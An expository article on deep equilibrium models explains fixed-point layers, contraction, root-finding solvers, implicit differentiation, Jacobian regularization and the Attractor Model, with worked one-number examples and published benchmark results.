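# Deep equilibrium models and implicit layers: networks whose outputs are defined as fixed points

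## What does it mean to define a layer's output as a fixed point?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network whose output is a fixed point, meaning a state that the network's single learned function returns unchanged. An ordinary network computes its output by applying a predetermined sequence of operations to its input, whereas a DEQ defines its output by an equation and uses a numerical procedure called a solver to search for a state that satisfies it.

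*Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Kolter and Koltun, 2019) introduced the design for language modelling. Researchers soon applied it to images, and *DEFlow* (2026) builds a reinforcement-learning method on it. The DEQ is one kind of implicit layer. *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) describes an implicit layer as specifying a condition that the solution should satisfy, whereas an ordinary layer specifies the computation to perform.

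### From a stack of layers to one equation

Take a standard network with $L$ layers. It holds a hidden state $z$, a long vector of numbers, and each layer turns the current state into the next:

$$z^{[i+1]} = f^{[i]}(z^{[i]}), \qquad i = 0, \dots, L-1, \qquad z^{[0]} = x.$$

Every $f^{[i]}$ has its own learned weights, and the input $x$ enters only at the first layer. Two changes lead toward a DEQ. Weight tying uses the same weights at every layer, so all the $f^{[i]}$ become one function. Input injection feeds $x$ into that function at every step. The result is an update map $f(z; x)$, which takes a hidden state and an input and returns a new hidden state.

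Input injection makes $x$ part of the map itself, so each input has its own map and its own fixed point. Without it, $x$ serves only as the starting state. If the map then pulls all states toward one point, enough repetitions erase the effect of $x$, and the network gives the same output for every input.

Tying the weights looks like a heavy restriction. In an appendix to *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019), Bai and his coauthors show that in principle it isn't one. Lay the hidden states of all $L$ layers end to end in one long vector, and build one large matrix that holds each layer's weights just below the diagonal. Each application of this matrix moves the computation down one layer, and after $L$ applications the long vector contains every hidden state of the original network. The price is width: the new state is as large as all the old ones together. (Nobody builds DEQs this way. In practice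 the matrices are dense.)

Applying the same map once more changes nothing, because every block already holds its final value. In the 2022 talk *Deep neural networks via monotone operators*, Kolter uses this to show that a one-layer DEQ can represent any feedforward network. But if every feedforward network is already the fixed point of some map, we learn almost nothing about a network from the fact that its output is a fixed point. The important questions are which map it is, how the state reaches the fixed point, and what happens after a disturbance.

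Now let the number of steps grow. If the states approach a limit $z^*$, and $f$ is continuous, that limit must satisfy

$$z^* = f(z^*; x).$$

Bai and his coauthors saw that trained weight-tied networks moved toward fixed points, with each extra layer contributing less than the one before. So they replaced the stack of layers with a solver that finds the fixed point directly from the equation $z = f(z; x)$. The fixed-point residual is the size of $f(z; x) - z$, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. It is unrelated to a residual connection, in which a block adds its output to its input. Any solver that drives the residual to zero can be used, and training can differentiate through the equation itself without backpropagating through the solver's steps.

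A looped model applies one tied block a chosen number of times and uses the resulting state, whether or not it is a fixed point. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (Song, Majumder and Lin, 2023) points out that a tied model and a DEQ can have the same parameters and differ only in how they use them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the paper's eight-step tied network scored 84.07%, against 81.75% for the matching DEQ, and took less than a fifth of the training time per batch. With a newer way of approximating the gradient, the larger DEQs matched or slightly outperformed the tied networks but were still slower.

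### A worked example with one number

Shrink the hidden state to a single number and let the update map be

$$f(z; x) = \tanh(wz + x),$$

where $w$ is the only weight and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Set $w = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, start from $z = 0$, and apply the map over and over. The states run 0.762, 0.881, 0.894, and then settle near 0.895. Start from −1 or from 50 and they settle at the same place.

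Changing the weight to $w = 2$ and the input to $x = 0$ gives three fixed points: 0, about 0.957, and about −0.957. Plain iteration from 0.01 moves away from 0, slowly at first (0.02, 0.04, 0.08), and reaches 0.956 after ten steps. Every positive start converges to 0.957 and every negative start to −0.957. Each of these two points is an attractor, a state that nearby trajectories approach, and the set of starts that lead to it is its basin of attraction. The fixed point at 0 separates the two basins and does not attract nearby trajectories.

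The slope of the map explains the difference. Near a fixed point, one step multiplies a small error by roughly the slope there, which for this map is $w(1 - z^{*2})$. At 0.895 in the first example, the slope is about 0.10, so each step removes about nine tenths of the remaining error. At ±0.957 it is about 0.17. At 0 it is 2, so each step roughly doubles the error. When the state is a vector, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of the update map with respect to the hidden state) replaces the slope. The fixed point is stable under plain iteration if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has absolute value below 1.

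The example is small enough that we can separate four properties that are easy to confuse: a fixed point exists, it is unique, it is stable, and the solver reaches it.

A fixed point always exists here because $\tanh$ is continuous and bounded, so its graph must cross the line where output equals input. The rectifier $\max(0, \cdot)$, the most common nonlinearity in deep networks, doesn't guarantee one. With $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, no state satisfies the equation, and iterating from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without bound. Kawaguchi (2021) notes in *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* that, in general, a DEQ's limit is not guaranteed to exist.

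A fixed point can be unique and still be unstable under plain iteration. In the $\tanh$ example with $w = -2$ and $x = 0$, the only fixed point is 0, but the slope there is −2, and iteration from any other start ends up alternating between 0.957 and −0.957. Moving only halfway at each step, to the average of $z$ and $f(z; x)$, fixes this. From 0.5, the states are then −0.131, 0.063, −0.031, and so on toward 0. This changes the solver but not the equation or its solution. Something similar happens in real networks. Bai and his coauthors found that stacked transformer iterations often fluctuated around a fixed point that Newton-type solvers located much more easily.

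A solver can also converge to an unstable fixed point. With $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, plain iteration from a start of 0.1 converges to 0.957. From the same start, Newton's method, which follows the residual's tangent line to zero, moves to −0.006 and is within a millionth of 0, the unstable fixed point, one step later. Even plain iteration stays at the unstable point if it starts at exactly 0, the usual starting state for a DEQ, because the residual there is zero. Bai and colleagues describe a DEQ's output as independent of the choice of root-finding algorithm. That holds when there is one fixed point, but when there are several, the output depends on the map, the starting point and the solver.

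### The contraction theorem

One condition settles these questions in a single stroke. A map is a contraction if it brings any two states closer by at least a fixed factor: there is some $r < 1$ with

$$\|f(z_1; x) - f(z_2; x)\| \le r\,\|z_1 - z_2\| \quad \text{for all } z_1, z_2.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point, and that plain iteration converges to it from any starting point. Each step of the iteration is at most $r < 1$ times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite and the sequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because the map is continuous. There can't be two fixed points, because the map would have to bring them closer together while leaving each where it is. The fixed point is also stable, because after $k$ steps the error is at most $r^k$ times the initial error.

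The slope of $\tanh(wz + x)$ with respect to $z$ never exceeds $|w|$ in absolute value, so $w = 0.5$ gives a contraction with $r = 0.5$ for every input $x$. This is why the iteration that started from 50 reached the same fixed point.

The theorem requires the map to bring any two states closer together, not just states near a fixed point. In the $w = 2$ example, the slope at 0.957 is only 0.17, so the map contracts nearby, but it still has two other fixed points. Liao, Xiong and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reviving and Improving Recurrent Back-Propagation* that an influential 2009 paper on graph neural networks wrongly treats the whole map as a contraction because its training method penalizes a large Jacobian at the fixed point. A penalty at one state doesn't guarantee that the map contracts everywhere.

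Contraction is sufficient but not necessary for a unique fixed point. Sato and Iiduka (2026) overstate the requirement in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* when they write that a unique solution is guaranteed only if the map is a contraction. With $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, the map moves some pairs of states farther apart, but iteration from any starting point still converges to its only fixed point, which is close to 1. Winston and Kolter give a weaker condition that, for the one-number map, requires only that $w$ be less than 1. It covers $w = -2$, where the fixed point is unique but plain iteration fails, and they provide other solvers that provably converge. *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) proves uniqueness in another way.

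Sato and Iiduka are right, though, that the update maps people train in practice are generally not contractions. A residual connection adds the state to the block's output, so the usual bound on the stretching factor becomes 1 plus the block's own factor, which can never prove that the map is a contraction. Normalization layers divide by a standard deviation that might be close to zero, in which case the worst-case bound runs into the hundreds. A network can behave much better than these bounds, but designers have to build in any guarantee, and doing so tends to make the network perform worse. Sato and Iiduka report a minor drop in accuracy, and Kolter says that networks built to satisfy the weaker condition do worse in practice than ordinary DEQs.

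### Older relatives, and a close cousin

Networks that settle are much older than DEQs. In 1987 Luis Almeida and Fernando Pineda independently found a way to train them, now called recurrent backpropagation. Pineda, in *Generalization of Backpropagation to Recurrent and Higher Order Neural Networks*, lets the units of a network evolve in continuous time according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + g(Wz) + x,$$

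which comes to rest exactly where $z = g(Wz) + x$. Training moves the resting point until its output units show the desired values. Pineda also describes a memory that works by basins: start the network in a state that holds part of a stored pattern, and it relaxes to the pattern whose basin contains that state. All of this needs stable fixed points. Pineda knew that some weights make the network oscillate for ever, and reported that in practice this was not a problem unless someone chose the weights specially.

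In *Fixed Point Analysis for Recurrent Networks*, Ottaway, Simard and Ballard examined 500 networks of 100 units with random weights and found two that had no stable fixed point. They found no such cases among networks of fewer than 50 units. They also trained a six-unit memory on four patterns. All four became stable fixed points, but the network also had a fifth fixed point that matched no pattern. This one had an eigenvalue of 1.27, so iteration would never settle there. They warned that unwanted stable fixed points become likely with harder tasks.

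Recurrent backpropagation then went largely unused for years, which Liao and colleagues attribute to its strong assumptions. Implicit layers came back in other forms, including optimization layers such as OptNet (2017), whose output is the solution to a small optimization problem that changes with each input. In 2019, Bai and colleagues applied equilibrium models at a larger scale and used an equilibrium in place of depth in modern architectures.

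Neural ODEs are the models most easily confused with DEQs. In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018), a network computes the rate of change of the hidden state, and a differential-equation solver uses it to compute the state over time. The output is the state at a chosen end time $T$ (*Latent Time Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, 2021), and the state need not have stopped changing by then. For example, if $dz/dt = \tanh(0.5z + 1) - z$ and the state starts at 0, it is about 0.52 at $T = 1$ and still changing. It reaches the equilibrium, 0.895 as before, only in the limit of infinite time.

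Kolter notes that neural ODEs, unlike DEQs, are guaranteed to have a unique solution. That solution is the path from a given starting point. With $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, the same equation still has one path from each starting point, but it has three equilibria.

The two designs coincide if the continuous one runs until its state stops changing. *Continuous Deep Equilibrium Models* (2022) does this with a solver that halts once the rate of change is close to zero. Continuous motion can also settle where plain iteration can't. With $w = -2$, the state moves smoothly to 0, whereas full steps jump across 0 each time without settling. The half-steps that made that example converge are a coarse approximation of the continuous motion.

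People who worry about AI safety ask whether a trained network might contain an optimizer, meaning an inner process that steers toward a target. A stable fixed point with a wide basin comes close to what Alex Flint means by an optimizing system, because the state converges to the same small target from many starting points and returns after a push. Iterating $\tanh(0.5z + 1)$ also does this, with one weight and nothing anyone would call a goal, so either very small systems count as optimizers or the worry is about more than convergence.

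## How does a deep equilibrium model find its fixed point and learn from it?

A DEQ's output has to satisfy $z = f(z; x)$. Subtracting $z$ from both sides turns this into a search for a root, a state at which a function equals zero:

$$g(z) = f(z; x) - z = 0.$$

The size of $g(z)$ is the fixed-point residual. A solver starts from some state, usually all zeros, evaluates $g$ there, uses the value to pick a new state, and repeats. Solvers differ in how they pick the new state.

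### Four ways to search

Plain iteration computes $z_{k+1} = z_k + g(z_k)$, which is the same as applying the update map once more. It needs no extra memory.

Newton's method replaces $g$ with its linear approximation at the current state and jumps to the root of that approximation:

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - (J - I)^{-1} g(z_k),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the update map at $z_k$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Close to the solution, the number of correct digits about doubles with each step. The trouble is the matrix. A state of $n$ numbers gives a Jacobian with $n^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $n^3$. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, point out that in real models $J$ can have more than a million rows and a million columns.

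Broyden's method, the solver in the 2019 experiments, avoids computing $J$. It keeps an estimate $B$ of the inverse matrix and corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose the last step changed the state by $\Delta z$ and the value of $g$ by $\Delta g$. The true inverse would send $\Delta g$ approximately to $\Delta z$, so the method changes $B$ until it does so exactly:

$$B_{\text{new}} = B + \frac{(\Delta z - B\,\Delta g)\,\Delta z^\top B}{\Delta z^\top B\,\Delta g}.$$

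The first estimate is $B = -I$, which makes the first step a plain iteration. The program stores each correction as just two vectors, so it never has to hold the full matrix.

*TorchDEQ* (Geng and Kolter, 2023), a software library for these models, also offers Anderson acceleration. This solver takes the last few states $z_i$ and finds weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and make $\sum_i \alpha_i\, g(z_i)$ as small as possible. The next state is $\sum_i \alpha_i f(z_i; x)$. Some weights can be negative, which lets the solver move beyond the states it has already visited.

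The one-number example $f(z; x) = \tanh(0.5z + 1)$ shows the difference in speed. Its fixed point is 0.8952. Starting from 0, the solvers are this far away after each step:

| Step | Plain iteration | Broyden or Anderson | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.00006 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 4 | 0.00014 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | below $10^{-15}$ |

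Broyden's method and an Anderson solver that keeps two states share a column because they are the same procedure when the unknown is a single number. Both fit a straight line through the last two values of $g$ and use the point where it crosses zero as the next estimate.

Plain iteration works well here because the map is a strong contraction. With $w = -2$ and $x = 0$, plain iteration never converges, but Broyden's method does. Starting from 0.5, its first three steps give −0.762, −0.043 and 0.017, and its fourth is within 0.00002 of the fixed point at 0.

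The solver stops when the residual falls below a tolerance or the solver reaches a step limit. In *Deep Equilibrium Models*, the tolerance was $\sqrt{T} \times 10^{-5}$ during training, where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens, and a thousand times larger at inference. The distance to the fixed point can be much larger than the residual. If the map is a contraction with factor $r$, that distance is at most the residual divided by $1 - r$, which is twice the residual when $r = 0.5$ and a hundred times the residual when $r = 0.99$.

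The fixed-point equation doesn't depend on the solver, so one can change the solver without changing the model. In *Neural Deep Equilibrium Solvers*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter trained a small network to guess the starting state and carry out the updates, using a learned version of Anderson acceleration. The learned solver made inference about twice as fast with no loss of accuracy, and increased the parameter count by 1–3%.

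### Differentiating an equation

Training requires computing how the loss changes when the weights change. In an ordinary network, backpropagation does this by working backwards through the layers, which requires storing each layer's intermediate values. Backpropagating through a DEQ's solver in the same way would use memory that grows with the number of solver steps. Implicit differentiation avoids this by differentiating the fixed-point equation instead of the solver's steps.

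Let $\theta$ stand for the weights. A change in $\theta$ affects the right-hand side of $z^* = f(z^*; x)$ in two ways: it changes $f$ directly, and it moves $z^*$, which is an input to $f$. Differentiating both sides therefore gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + J\,\frac{dz^*}{d\theta},$$

with $J$ and $\partial f/\partial\theta$ evaluated at $z^*$. Collecting the terms that contain $dz^*/d\theta$ gives

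$$\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The implicit function theorem guarantees that this derivative exists, even at an unstable fixed point, if $I - J$ has an inverse, which means that no eigenvalue of $J$ equals 1.

In the tanh example the only weight is $w$. Its direct effect is $\partial f/\partial w = z^*(1 - z^{*2}) \approx 0.178$, and the slope $J$ is about 0.099, so

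$$\frac{dz^*}{dw} \approx \frac{0.178}{1 - 0.099} \approx 0.197.$$

We can check this by changing the weight. Raising $w$ from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the fixed point from 0.8952 to 0.8972, a slope of about 0.20. The inverse raises the derivative from 0.178 to 0.197 because a larger $z^*$ goes back into the map and makes $z^*$ a little larger again.

A real network can't afford the inverse matrix, but it doesn't need it. Training needs only the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, and for that it is enough to know one vector, $u^\top = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^*}(I - J)^{-1}$. Multiplying both sides by $I - J$ and rearranging gives

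$$u^\top = u^\top J + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^*}.$$

This is a linear fixed-point equation, and the same solvers work on it. Each step needs the product $u^\top J$, which standard software computes by backpropagating once through $f$, without writing out $J$. When the solver has found $u$, the gradient is $u^\top\,\partial f/\partial\theta$.

This calculation needs only the fixed point, the input and the weights, not the steps the forward solver took. Backpropagation therefore takes the memory of one application of $f$, however many steps the solver ran. The solver does need some memory of its own. Broyden's method stores two vectors per step, even at inference, when an ordinary network would have nothing to store.

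The gradient formula is exact only at an exact fixed point. Geng and colleagues note that if the solver stops early, the result is generally not the true gradient of any computation the network carried out.

Defining a layer by an equation also changes what stacking does. Ordinary networks gain power from additional layers, so one might expect a stack of DEQs to do more than a single one. *Deep Equilibrium Models* includes a proof that it doesn't. Suppose the first DEQ solves $a = f_1(a; x)$ and the second takes the result as its input and solves $b = f_2(b; a)$. Put $a$ and $b$ into one longer state and update them together:

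$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; \big(f_1(a; x),\; f_2(b; a)\big).$$

The two equilibria side by side are a fixed point of this combined map, so one wider DEQ gives the same output. It is also just as stable, because the update of $a$ does not depend on $b$, so the eigenvalues of the combined Jacobian are those of the two separate Jacobians. The theorem is about what a DEQ can represent if its state is large enough, not whether two small DEQs or one large one would be easier to train.

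### The 2019 experiments

Bai, Kolter and Koltun tried the method on language modelling, using a Transformer block as the update map. The state held one vector per token, and the solver solved for the equilibrium of the whole sequence at once. They injected the input into the attention layer at every step and ended the block with a normalization layer, which keeps the states within a limited range.

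The main test was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with more than 100 million words. The usual score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The DEQ reached 23.2, against 23.6 for an 18-layer Transformer-XL, a strong model of the time. Both had about 110 million parameters. In training, the DEQ used 3.7 GB of memory and the Transformer-XL used 9.0 GB, measured on sequences of 150 tokens in batches of 15 and excluding word embeddings.

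The DEQ saved memory but took 2.82 times as long to train and 1.76 times as long to run. Gradient checkpointing also saves memory, by storing only some of the layers and recomputing the rest during backpropagation. On a 70-layer convolutional model, it cut memory from 24.7 GB to 5.2 GB, while the DEQ version of that model used 3.3 GB.

### Cheaper gradients

Part of the extra time goes into the backward equation, which took early DEQs more than 30 Broyden steps. In 2021 two groups asked whether training needs the exact answer. Both started from the Neumann series,

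$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \cdots,$$

which converges if every eigenvalue of $J$ has absolute value below 1. Each further term accounts for the effect of a weight change that has passed through the map one more time. In the tanh example, one term gives 0.178, two give 0.195 and three give 0.1972, compared with an exact value of 0.1974.

Jacobian-free backpropagation (JFB; Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the first term. A few lines of code run the solver without recording anything, apply $f$ once more with recording on, and backpropagate through that one application. In the example this gives 0.178, which is 10% too small but has the right sign.

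A gradient that points roughly the right way is often enough, since a small step along it still lowers the loss. Wu Fung and colleagues prove that the one-step gradient points roughly the right way under two main conditions. The map must be a contraction with some factor $\gamma$, and the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights can't exceed $1/\gamma$. The second condition is easy to meet when the map contracts strongly, but almost impossible as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Wu Fung and colleagues didn't enforce it in their experiments, and training still worked.

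The shortcut can fail at an unstable fixed point. In the tanh example with $w = 2$ and $x = 0$, the slope at the unstable fixed point is 2. The exact formula gives $dz^*/dx = 1/(1 - 2) = -1$, so raising $x$ moves this fixed point down. The one-step gradient is $+1$, which has the wrong sign, and adding more terms of the series gives 3 and then 7. A DEQ that uses a powerful solver to reach unstable fixed points therefore can't rely on these approximations.

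On CIFAR-10, the one-step gradient cut the time for one pass through the data from 531 seconds to 147. Accuracy rose from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the two setups also differed in other ways. Wu Fung and colleagues used batch normalization with the one-step gradient but had to remove it with the exact gradient, because the backward solver didn't converge with it. They also tuned the exact method less carefully. The time saving is convincing, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence that a cruder gradient is better.

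Geng and colleagues keep a few more terms and add damping. Their phantom gradient replaces the inverse with

$$\lambda\,(I + M + M^2 + \cdots + M^{k-1}), \qquad M = \lambda J + (1 - \lambda) I,$$

where $k$ is the number of terms and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each damped step moves. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a setting they use for images, the tanh example gives 0.187. Two undamped terms did better than that, but a small $\lambda$ keeps the sum numerically well behaved when the Jacobian isn't.

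In the preferred version of the phantom gradient, the network takes $k$ damped steps after the solver stops and backpropagates through them. This gives the true gradient of those steps, even if the solver missed the fixed point. That helps early in training, when the solver often can't find an accurate fixed point. Because of this difficulty, DEQ training usually begins with a phase that treats the network as an ordinary weight-tied stack. Skipping that phase cut the accuracy of one small image model from 85.0% to 82.3%. The phantom gradient makes a separate phase unnecessary, because using it at first amounts to training a shallow weight-tied network.

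Phantom gradients sped up training on images by 1.4 to 1.7 times and slightly raised accuracy, from 93.8% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 75.7% on the much larger ImageNet. On the language dataset WikiText-103, however, perplexity worsened from 24.0 to 25.7, and Geng and colleagues got it back to 24.0 only by giving the forward solver more steps and penalizing large Jacobians.

### Why solving gets harder during training

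That penalty addresses a problem that was already visible in 2019. As a DEQ gets better at its task, its solver needs more steps. Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, report this for all earlier DEQs, some of which needed more than three times as many steps by the end of training.

The slowdown comes from the Jacobian $J$. Near a fixed point, each plain iteration multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by the spectral radius of $J$, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes 3 steps if the spectral radius is 0.1, 66 if it is 0.9, and 688 if it is 0.99. The backward equation contains the same $J$, so it gets harder to solve as the forward iteration slows.

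But why would training make the Jacobian larger? Bai and colleagues suggest that a map that converges slowly behaves like a deeper network, and training favours depth. It may also be enough that the loss depends only on where the fixed point is, and not on how easy it is to reach. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Gradient flow for deep equilibrium single-index models*, analyse a case simple enough to show this. Their linear DEQ solves

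$$y = \theta_1 x + \theta_2 y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{\theta_1 x}{1 - \theta_2}.$$

Many pairs of weights give the same output. The paper proves that if training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, $\theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2$ never changes, and $\theta_2$ never reaches 1, where the model would break down. But $\theta_2$ can still fall below −1, where plain iteration diverges. Suppose the true relation is $y = 0.1x$ and training starts at $\theta_1 = 3$, $\theta_2 = 0$. The paper's theorems imply that training ends near $\theta_1 = 0.31$, $\theta_2 = -2.15$. The output is then exactly right, but plain iteration, which converged in a single step at the start of training, now diverges.

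In practice, people cap the number of solver steps, and a low cap worsens results. When Bai and colleagues stopped a trained DEQ after 12 steps instead of 30, its perplexity on WikiText-103 rose from 24.0 to 29.2. Training with a cap below 20 often diverged because the gradients became too noisy. Training was also sensitive to small design changes. Without a normalization layer at the end of the block, it broke down after about 25,000 training steps.

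Their remedy, Jacobian regularization, adds a penalty to the loss. Computing the spectral radius during training would cost too much, so they penalize the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of $J$ and is never smaller than the spectral radius. Even this doesn't require the whole matrix. If $\epsilon$ is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the average of $\|\epsilon^\top J\|^2$ is exactly the squared Frobenius norm. One random vector per training step turned out to be enough:

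$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \gamma\,\frac{\|\epsilon^\top J\|^2}{d},$$

where $d$ is the size of the state and $\gamma$ here sets the strength of the penalty.

On WikiText-103, the penalty cut the number of solver steps from 30 to between 12 and 14. Training time fell from 3.1 times that of a Transformer-XL to about 1.5 times, but perplexity rose from 24.0 to between 24.5 and 24.9. On ImageNet, the number of steps fell from 27 to 14, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%.

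In a toy experiment in the same paper, Bai and colleagues trained a 200-parameter DEQ to fit a curve, once without the penalty and twice with it. All three networks learned almost the same curve of fixed points, but the penalized maps were much flatter around those points, and their solvers converged much faster. The penalty can therefore change how strongly a DEQ's fixed points attract nearby states while barely changing what the DEQ computes.

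Bai and colleagues say that the penalty eases the growing instability but doesn't fundamentally solve it. The solver slows down again if the penalty is too weak, and accuracy suffers if it is too strong. Monotone networks instead build a guarantee into the weights.

### Is the equilibrium worth the trouble?

A looped model trained by ordinary backpropagation looks attractive because it avoids the machinery a DEQ needs to find and differentiate a fixed point. Song and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches, on CIFAR-10. They built three kinds of network in both forms and, in the main comparisons, chose training settings that favoured the DEQ. The looped, weight-tied versions were about 2% more accurate than the original DEQs and ran five to ten times faster.

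The phantom gradient, a newer gradient, let the larger DEQs catch up with weight-tied networks in accuracy. The largest DEQ scored 94.70% and its weight-tied counterpart 94.54%, but the DEQ took 2.7 times as long per batch. The smallest DEQ took seven times as long as its counterpart and was still less accurate.

This is a strong case against DEQs for small image classifiers, where eight steps are plenty and memory isn't scarce. It says less about language. The memory of a weight-tied network grows with every step, and DEQs held up better in the comparisons in *Deep Equilibrium Models*. The 70-layer convolutional model mentioned above is weight-tied too, and its DEQ version had about the same perplexity on WikiText-103, 29.0 against 29.2. On Penn Treebank, a much smaller collection of text, the DEQ scored 57.1 and a 60-layer version of the convolutional model 57.0. The gap was wider for Transformers: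 a small DEQ reached 32.4 on WikiText-103, against 34.9 for a 16-layer weight-tied Transformer-XL, and used 1.1 GB of memory instead of 6.8 GB. (The people who ran these comparisons were the inventors of the DEQ.)

### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, make a new case for equilibrium in language models, encouraged by evidence that looped language models often settle without a solver. Their Attractor Model has two parts. The backbone is an ordinary Transformer that computes a proposal $y_0$ for the output embedding, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. A much smaller attractor module then acts as the update map, and an Anderson solver looks for

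$$y^* = f(y^*; y_0),$$

starting from $y_0$. The proposal is thus both the starting state and the injected input. The original DEQ starts from zero and solves for a hidden state that a separate output layer has to interpret. Here every state along the way is already in the output space, so one can stop anywhere and read off a prediction.

In a test of models with 60 million parameters, a standard DEQ had a perplexity of 42.2 and took 14.6 solver steps on average, compared with 34.1 and 8.4 for the Attractor Model. Input injection was essential. When the proposal served only as the starting state, just 12% of validation tokens converged within the step limit, and perplexity rose to 51.9.

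The larger comparison includes a looped language model called Parcae and a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer trained on twice as many tokens. Lambada tests whether a model can predict a word that depends on a long passage. Core and Core-Extended are scores on collections of tasks, where higher is better.

| Model | Validation perplexity | Lambada perplexity | Core | Core-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
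| Transformer, 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 | 14.20 |
| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 | 15.19 |
| Attractor Model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 | 15.42 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 | 15.90 |

The Attractor Model beats both models of its own size on every measure. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also say that it outperforms the 1.3B Transformer, which is true for Lambada and Core but not for the other two columns.

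They report 25–31% less training computation than Parcae, another looped model, because the solver often stops early and they mostly use the one-step gradient. The Attractor Model still uses more computation than a plain Transformer. They describe the 770M models as matched in parameters, but the settings they list give the Transformer 18 layers and the Attractor Model 37 of the same width, with 35 in the backbone and two in the attractor module. Training runs those two layers for at least six solver steps, so a forward pass takes at least 47 layer applications, against 18 for the Transformer.

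The one-step gradient did little harm in the 60-million-parameter test, where the exact gradient improved perplexity by only 0.14 and made each training step 2.7 times as long. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, with about a thousand training examples, the researchers found the one-step gradient too crude and switched to phantom gradients. They cite an earlier recursive model whose Sudoku accuracy fell from 87.4% to 56.5% when its developer used a one-step gradient. Their settings for the 770-million-parameter language model list a full Anderson solve for the backward equation, so the largest result may not have relied on the one-step gradient.

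As training goes on, the backbone's proposal moves so close to the fixed point that the solver barely changes it, an effect the authors call equilibrium internalization. In their experiment, a standard DEQ needed more and more solver steps during training, whereas the Attractor Model soon dropped to the minimum and stayed there. After training, one solver step gave the best results at every model size, and removing the solver altogether made results only slightly worse. The 140M model with no solver steps did as well as or better than the 140M Parcae with eight.

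Their explanation is that the equilibrium acts as a moving teacher. The loss is computed only on $y^*$, but $y^*$ depends on $y_0$, so the gradient passes through the fixed point and also trains the backbone. This makes internalization plausible but not inevitable, since nothing in the loss directly rewards a proposal for being close to $y^*$.

They also argue that training with the exact gradient keeps the map convergent, because $(I - J)^{-1}$ grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1, which creates a barrier. The linear DEQ above is a counterexample. Its slope goes past −1, where the map stops converging, but $1/(1 - \theta_2)$ is only 0.5 at that point. The one-step gradient leaves out the inverse, so it has no such barrier. The stability they observed seems more likely to come from the good starting point that the backbone provides.

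It is also hard to tell how much the attractor module contributes. The 770M model's backbone is a 35-layer Transformer, nearly twice as deep as the baseline of the same size, and it might have done well even if trained without a solver. Training that backbone alone would settle the question. With its solver removed, an Attractor Model is an ordinary feedforward network at inference. Its output lies close to a fixed point, but the network does not iterate to reach it.

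## When is the fixed point the solution of an optimization problem?

A network settling to a fixed point resembles a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, with an energy function in place of height. This function assigns each state a single number, which the dynamics lower. A loose version of the idea requires only that the energy fall. Any contraction satisfies it, because the distance to the fixed point falls at every step and can serve as the energy. A strict version requires the state to move in the direction of steepest descent, so that the network performs gradient descent on its energy. Many networks that converge reliably don't meet this stricter requirement.

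### The symmetry test

One plain iteration moves the state by $g(z) = f(z; x) - z$. We can picture $g$ as an arrow at every state, and call the whole collection of arrows the update field. Suppose each arrow points straight downhill on some energy function $E$ and is as long as the slope is steep:

$$f(z; x) - z = -\nabla E(z).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $z$ gives $J - I$ on the left and minus the matrix of second derivatives of $E$ on the right. That matrix is symmetric because the order of differentiation makes no difference, so the Jacobian $J$ must be symmetric too. Laborieux and Zenke (2023) derive the same condition in *Improving Equilibrium Propagation Without Weight Symmetry Through Jacobian Homeostasis*. In a network, it means that a small change in unit 1 affects the update of unit 2 exactly as much as the same change in unit 2 affects the update of unit 1. Conversely,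 if a smooth map has a symmetric Jacobian at every state, one can build $E$ by adding up the arrows along a path, because every path to the same state gives the same total.

A map of one number always passes, since a matrix with one entry is symmetric. All the $\tanh(wz + x)$ examples therefore have an energy:

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 - \tfrac{1}{w}\ln\cosh(wz + x).$$

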